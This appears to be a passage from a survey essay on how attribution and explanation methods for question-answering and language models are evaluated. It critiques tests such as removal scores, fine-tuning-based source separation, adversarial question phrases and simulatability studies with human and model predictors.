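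Some results contradict earlier tests. In Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random. Grad-CAM did better than Guided Backpropagation in another test, which randomized the network's weights to see whether the maps changed. Guided Backpropagation's maps do depend on the question, at least on this network, although critics suspected that the method ignores much of what the network has learned. It put 0.58 of its 0.72 on the right object, whereas a map that only traced outlines would spread its scores over all the objects.

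### Whether the model used the relevant object

The random labels in the bird experiment forced the model to use only the marked pixels, but the CLEVR key doesn't. The question determines which object is relevant, but the model may also use other parts of the image. A shadow, which is background in the key, can reveal an object's shape. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", a model may also have to check that other objects don't fit the description. Integrated Gradients put 97% of its scores on objects but only 71% on the right one. The 26% on other objects could be an error, or it could reflect comparisons that the Relation Network makes.

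Arras and colleagues tried to check whether the model looks mainly at the target object by using questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions, almost the same as the 0.85 on all simple questions. They conclude that the model looks mainly at the target object whatever the question. The argument is partly circular because it uses attributions to validate the ground truth that is supposed to test them. The scenes are computer-rendered, so one could instead change the colour of the target object or of another object and see which change alters the answer.

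The same difficulty arises in testing explanations of graph networks, which process nodes and links. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a trained network may rely on something entirely different from the designated explanation, in which case it is a mistake to judge a method by whether it recovers that explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists further problems with planting a pattern in the data and treating it as the correct explanation. Part of the pattern may be enough for the right answer, the network may have learned the task badly, or a trivial rule such as "highlight the nearest nodes" may match the pattern by coincidence.

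When a language model doesn't get its answer from the marked text, it most often gets it from memory. For example, one question in the story-and-science test by Pramanik and colleagues is which part of a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place in. Most language models could answer "leaves" without any passage.

### Knowledge in the text and in the weights

In-weight knowledge is what a model learned in training and can use without finding it in the supplied text. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues planted such knowledge in a model to examine how it affects attribution. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains. When a sentence states a fact already stored in the model's weights, its text contributes little, even though its content supports the answer.

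They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity documents with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. To check that the models had learned something, they tested them on multiple-choice questions without supporting text. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 such questions, each with six passages. Three passages come from documents used for fine-tuning and three from documents left out of it. GPT-4o chose passages relevant to the question, then smoothed the shuffled passages into one continuous text, keeping track of where each part came from.

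Trinh and colleagues compare attribution methods with four measures:

- **Base-model context attribution score (BCS).** This tests the top k passages on the original model, by correct answers instead of log-probabilities. Suppose accuracy is 40% without passages, 80% with all six, 70% with only the top k and 60% without the top k. The top k recover 30 of the 40 points gained from the passages, so their utility is 0.75. Removing them loses 20 of the 40 points, so their removal impact is 0.50. BCS is the geometric mean, √(0.75 × 0.50) = 0.61.
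- **Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC).** This is the RBO, a top-weighted similarity, between a method's rankings of the six passages before and after fine-tuning.
- **Attribution preservation score (APS).** This is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC. With a BCS of 0.61 and a CAC of 0.40, it is 0.48.
- **Source separation precision (SSP).** This is the share of passages that a method correctly assigns to one of two groups, those from the fine-tuning documents and those from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5.

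The methods tested were ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly halves the text and keeps the highest-scoring parts. A part's score is either the effect of removing it or how much it raises the answer's probability on its own. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the passages.

### What changed after fine-tuning

The RBO between rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so for some methods it barely exceeded the 0.33 expected from unrelated rankings. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell, while TokenShapley's changed little.

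Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should keep its ranking, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. That is reasonable if attribution measures support, but if it measures what the model relied on, the ranking should change once the model can answer without some of the passages. A low RBO therefore shows that the scores depend on what the model has learned, but not that they misidentify what it relied on. Repeating the attribution on an unchanged model would show how much of the change comes from random sampling in methods such as ContextCite.

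Source separation was close to chance for every method, with a best result of 0.52 for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. None of these methods normally outputs a source label, so Trinh and colleagues added rules for converting scores into labels. For AttriBoT, a passage with at least one sixth of the total positive score counts as contributing through the text, and any other passage counts as known from training. Under this rule, a method that correctly gives all the credit to one new passage scores only 0.67, because that passage and the three known ones are labeled correctly but the other two new ones are not. The choice of threshold can't explain the whole failure, because on the two smaller models no threshold separated the groups.

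The test's design explains the result better. The test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages. The model needs neither the known passages nor the new ones for those questions, so a faithful method could give both low scores. The labels also record which documents the fine-tuning used, not what the model relied on for a given answer. A new passage may be irrelevant or may repeat something from pretraining, and the model may still read a passage it has seen before. The result does show that one can't use these scores to tell where else a passage's content is stored.

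The classifiers that Brink and colleagues trained on internal states were much better at telling whether an answer came from memory or from reading, scoring up to 0.96. They also transferred to ordinary questions from SQuAD and WebQuestions, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99. Some of the signal comes from the prompts' wording, since classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. The two results don't conflict, because Brink and colleagues classify a whole answer while Trinh and colleagues classify each passage. Together they suggest that a model's internal states contain information about the source of an answer that removal scores don't capture.

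### Rankings by probability and by correct answers

Trinh and colleagues also ran the usual removal tests on other datasets. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with BCS for the single top passage on WMDP-Cyber++:

| Model and method | Top-1 drop | LDS | BCS, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ContextCite | 41.66 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, AttriBoT | 23.29 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B, TracLLM | 22.32 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
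| Llama-3-8B, TokenShapley | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, ContextCite | 45.20 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT | 92.24 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, TracLLM | 88.65 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley | 3.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, ContextCite | 26.51 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, AttriBoT | 27.02 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, TracLLM | 25.79 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, TokenShapley | 1.24 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

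ContextCite had the highest LDS on all three models and all five datasets that Trinh and colleagues tested, as expected of a method that fits the effects of random ablations. TracLLM never led on LDS or top-1 drop, but it had the highest BCS in seven of nine combinations of model and k. Trinh and colleagues conclude that probability-based measures do not capture everything that makes an attribution good.

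The comparison can't fully support that conclusion, because the removal tests and BCS used different questions and texts. BCS may also favour TracLLM, as LDS favours ContextCite, because half of BCS measures how well the top passages do on their own, and TracLLM scores passages partly by their effect on their own. On Llama-3-8B, the utility and removal impact of three of the four methods are multiples of one eighth. The gain from the passages may therefore have been as few as eight questions. If so, one answer would change a score by 0.125.

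On top-1 drop, AttriBoT led in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but on Llama-3-8B it lost to ContextCite on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and the news summaries. In the TyDi QA case, removing AttriBoT's top five sources lowered the log-probability by 51.57, less than the 64.23 from removing ContextCite's top source alone. These losses are puzzling because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, which no method can beat on this measure if the removals and responses are the same. The paper's formula for AttriBoT is exact leave-one-out, so either the experiments used a rough approximation or the methods' removals or responses differed. Until the cause is known, the gaps between these two methods on Llama-3-8B are not good evidence about either of them.

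### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

A well-known fact usually appears many times in a model's pretraining data, in different wordings and among unrelated texts. In this experiment, the models learned from a narrow set of documents in three rounds of training, through a small number of added weights. Knowledge learned this way might be easier to disturb or more closely tied to the documents' wording. Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because the developers of these models don't publish their training data, and they suggest repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning settings. They also describe the questions and answers used in source separation as coming from the training data. If the models trained on the questions, they may have memorized answers without learning the content of the passages.

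Invented facts would give more control. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces answers to training documents, fine-tunes a model on fictitious facts that it can't have learned in pretraining, and varies how many documents state each fact. The same design could test passage attribution by measuring how quickly a passage's score falls as the model sees its content more often in training.

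Brink and colleagues avoid fine-tuning by testing what a model has already learned from Wikipedia. They ask for each name with three kinds of prompt and treat it as unknown only if all three fail. This uses real pretrained knowledge, but three failed prompts don't prove that the knowledge is missing, since a fourth wording might have worked.

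## Using attributions to predict and change a model's answers

An attribution should help someone predict what a model will do when the question or passage changes. Suppose the attribution for "Bern" gives high scores to "In which city" and "born" but almost none to "Salginatobel Bridge". One can then predict that adding the sentence "The engineer Paul Keller was born in Basel" may change the answer to "Basel". If the bridge's name instead has a high score, the model is more likely to keep its answer. Running the model on the longer passage shows which prediction was right.

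Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their counterfactual test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. Unlike a removal test, this test can use ordinary text, and the attribution does not decide which words change. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, argue that a fully faithful and complete explanation would make accurate prediction possible. Failure therefore counts against an explanation if the predictor knows how to use it. Success is weaker evidence, because a predictor may succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

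### Finding words that change the answer

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to three question-answering models, one each for images, tables and passages. They used an empty question as the reference input and left the image, table or passage unchanged, so the scores show the influence of the question's words. The image model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". The word "symmetrical" had a low score, and replacing it with "spherical" did not change the answer.

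Mudrakarta and colleagues' overstability test measures how little of the question a model needs. They counted how often each word was among those that Integrated Gradients scored highest in a question, then deleted all but the most frequent of these words from every question. With only the word "color" left, the image model kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%. But it kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no question, so the word may have added as little as 3.5 percentage points. The table model needed five items to reach half of its accuracy: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a symbol for a match between question and table. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not repeat the test with words chosen at random or by frequency alone, so it shows that the models need few words, but not that Integrated Gradients is a good way to choose them.

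They then wrote phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning but contain generic words with high scores. For comparison, they wrote similar phrases from words with low scores. The table shows the image model's accuracy with each phrase placed before the question:

| Added phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| High scores: "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| High scores: "in not many words" | 32.5% |
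| High scores: "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| Correct with all three high-scoring phrases | 19.0% |
| Low scores: "tell me" | 51.3% |
| Low scores: "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Low scores: "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| Correct with all three low-scoring phrases | 46.9% |

On questions about tables, four high-scoring phrases, each placed before or after the question, cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two of those phrases cut it to 5.6%, compared with 27.1% for two low-scoring phrases.

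These controls show that the scores helped to separate disruptive words from fairly harmless ones. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not compare Integrated Gradients with attention weights, leave-one-out or any other attribution method. The attacks therefore prove that the models had a serious weakness, but not that Integrated Gradients was the best way to find it, or that finding it required an attribution method at all. Words such as "many" and "what" usually indicate the type of answer a question calls for, so someone familiar with these models might have guessed that they would be disruptive. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, a follow-up from 2020, used the same attribution method to write misleading questions about images.

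For passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues used an attack that Jia and Liang published in 2017. It adds a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Of 1,000 such attacks, 508 succeeded. Attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. These rates imply groups of about 400 and 600 attacks. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

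This is a modest gain, and word overlap could explain some of it. A sentence that repeats more of the question's nouns is probably more misleading, regardless of those nouns' attribution scores. Checking this would require comparing sentences that lack a high-scoring noun with sentences that lack a low-scoring one. Mudrakarta and colleagues also made several failed attacks succeed by restoring high-scoring words, but a few chosen examples don't show how often this works.

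Attributions can also change answers for the better, as when AT2 selected the passages for a shorter prompt.

### Hypotheses about hand-built counterfactuals

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, compared several attribution methods on the same altered inputs. They tested a hypothesis about a RoBERTa model, a variant of BERT, by altering the text, then tried to predict the result from the attribution for the original input alone.

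One hypothesis concerned yes/no questions from HotpotQA, such as whether two films are both documentaries. Ye and colleagues wrote three altered versions of each of 50 questions, in this case by replacing "documentary" with "romance" for the first film, the second, or both. A model that compares the films should change its answer for at least one of these versions. Integrated Gradients gave both mentions of "documentary" high scores, which suggests that the model compares the films, but it answered "yes" to the original and all three altered versions. Ye and colleagues predicted a changed answer if the scores of the words they would replace added up to more than a threshold.

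Another 50 questions from HotpotQA needed two facts, like the bridge question. The hypothesis was that the model used the whole question rather than only its main part, such as "In which city was the designer born?" Two of the researchers each added a sentence that answered only this main part. The prediction was that the added sentence would mislead the model if a high share of the question's total attribution fell on the main part.

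The largest test used 276 SQuAD questions, each with at least four of Jia and Liang's attacks. The hypothesis was that the model would resist all the attacks, and the prediction depended on the scores of proper nouns and numbers in the question.

Two of the methods score pairs of tokens by combining attention with gradients. Attention attribution applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to the attention weights:

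score(i, j) = Σ aᵢⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA) / ∂aᵢⱼ dα

where A contains all the attention weights, aᵢⱼ is the weight between tokens i and j, F is the target score, and the sum runs over heads and layers. Attention in higher layers normally depends on the layers below, so scaling every layer at once can distort the gradients. Ye and colleagues therefore proposed a layer-wise version that scales one layer at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual.

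The table gives accuracy and AUC in percent. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a case in which the hypothesis held above one in which it did not, so guessing gives an AUC of 50. DiffMask learns which tokens the model doesn't need, and Archipelago measures interactions between tokens by masking nearly everything else.

| Predictor | Yes/no, accuracy | Yes/no, AUC | Two facts, accuracy | Two facts, AUC | SQuAD, accuracy | SQuAD, AUC |
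|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 52.0 | – | 56.0 | – | 52.1 | – |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 49.8 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
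| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

The accuracies are too high because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the questions they were testing. On the yes/no questions, predictions based on the model's confidence were 64% accurate, although their AUC was no better than guessing. AUC is the safer measure because it needs no threshold. By AUC, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all did better than confidence on every test, so their attributions contained some information about what the model would do.

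Ye and colleagues conclude that scores for pairs of tokens suit reading comprehension better than scores for single tokens. The table supports this only for their own layer-wise method. Archipelago also scores pairs but did badly, and ordinary attention attribution was worse than the three common single-token methods on yes/no questions. The layer-wise method's lead over SHAP on two-fact questions is only one question out of 50, or two percentage points. Its lead on yes/no questions is larger and statistically significant. The comparison did not include raw attention weights or leave-one-out scores.

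A poor result can also come from the rule that turns scores into a prediction. Ye and colleagues note that DiffMask gives high scores to many tokens because it decides which ones to keep, so summing its scores over a few words may not work well. They also found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer. They suspect that the model had learned where answers usually occur, which none of these attributions could reveal.

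### How much word type explains

The rule in the SQuAD test looks only at proper nouns and numbers, so some of its success could come from the kinds of words in a question, regardless of their scores. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, controlled for this in a related task, predicting whether a model's answer is correct. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD and tested it on other data. They then trained a small classifier on 500 examples to recognize wrong answers, using the total attribution on each type of word in the question and passage. The control classifier received the same word types without the attributions. Both classifiers also used the model's confidence and the lengths of the passage and answer.

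| Data | Confidence alone | Control without attributions | With LIME | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 65.3% |

On TriviaQA, LIME improves on confidence by 5.0 points, but the control achieves 4.2 of these without any attributions. On adversarial SQuAD, most of the gain comes from the attributions. Every passage there contains a misleading sentence that resembles the question, and LIME can show whether the model used the names in the question. Attributions may therefore help a lot with one known weakness but only a little with ordinary mistakes.

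### People and language models as predictors

Attributions have helped people less than they helped these classifiers. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to predict a model's answers to questions about images. Workers who had never seen the model's answers were right 21.27% of the time, while others who had received feedback on 50 examples were right 51.11% of the time. Adding attention maps or Grad-CAM made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

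Language models can replace the human predictors and make larger tests affordable. Mills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict another model's yes/no answers from ten examples, with or without a list of the 25 tokens that an attribution method scored highest. The questions concerned topics such as moral dilemmas and had no correct answer, so GPT-4 could not predict the model's answers simply by solving the questions. The researchers measured GPT-4's error by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. For the two models tested, the average error was 0.10 and 0.08 both without explanations and with last-layer attention, and 0.10 and 0.09 with Integrated Gradients.

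This result can't be due entirely to GPT-4 being unable to use explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, even a vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30. A list of tokens may still be harder for GPT-4 to use than a description in words.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested a perturbation method related to SHAP on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5 mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, first without an explanation and then with one. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

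| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scored sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Model's explanation, written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered. But the prompts for GPT-5 mini left out the passage, so a quoted sentence also supplied text that could answer the second question. The top-scored sentence may have supplied such text more often than a random one. Supplying the whole passage in both conditions would remove this advantage.

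The gain from Llama's top-scored sentence also depended on the predictor, falling from 16.9 points with GPT-5 mini to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1. The design is less direct than that of Ye and colleagues, because even a perfect attribution for one question may give no information about how the model will answer another.

Several other recent tests of explanations that models write about themselves have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations help predict the behaviour of frontier models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models' explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After further training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, often incorrect claims.

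### Controls for guesses, easy cases and leaked answers

To measure how much an attribution adds to a predictor's own guess, the same predictor can also make predictions without the attribution and with its scores shuffled among the words. For hand-written attacks like those of Mudrakarta and colleagues, one group of writers could see the attributions while another saw only examples of the model's answers. If both groups wrote equally damaging phrases, the attributions would have added nothing.

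Hase and Bansal had students predict how models would classify film reviews and people's incomes, with and without explanations. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs so that students could not do well just by giving the right answer. Every student had to make a prediction for every case, so a method could not score well by covering only easy cases. LIME improved prediction accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income data. On film reviews the gain was 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

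Choosing the altered questions before computing any attributions would also guard against picking easy cases. Thresholds should come from a separate set of questions. To control for word type, one can shuffle scores only among words of the same type, such as two proper nouns. If predictions made from the shuffled scores are equally good, the attributions added no information beyond word type.

An explanation can also leak the answer it is supposed to help predict. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a useless method that highlights the first word for one answer and the second word for another, so anyone who knows the code can predict the model's answers perfectly. To avoid this, they train a second model to imitate the first and provide explanations during training but not at test time, when the second model has to predict new outputs.

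Another control is to swap explanations between models, as Hong and Roth did with written reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or task that was not specific to Llama. Swapping attributions in the same way would show how much of the 16.9-point gain from Llama's top-scored sentence reflects what Llama itself relied on.
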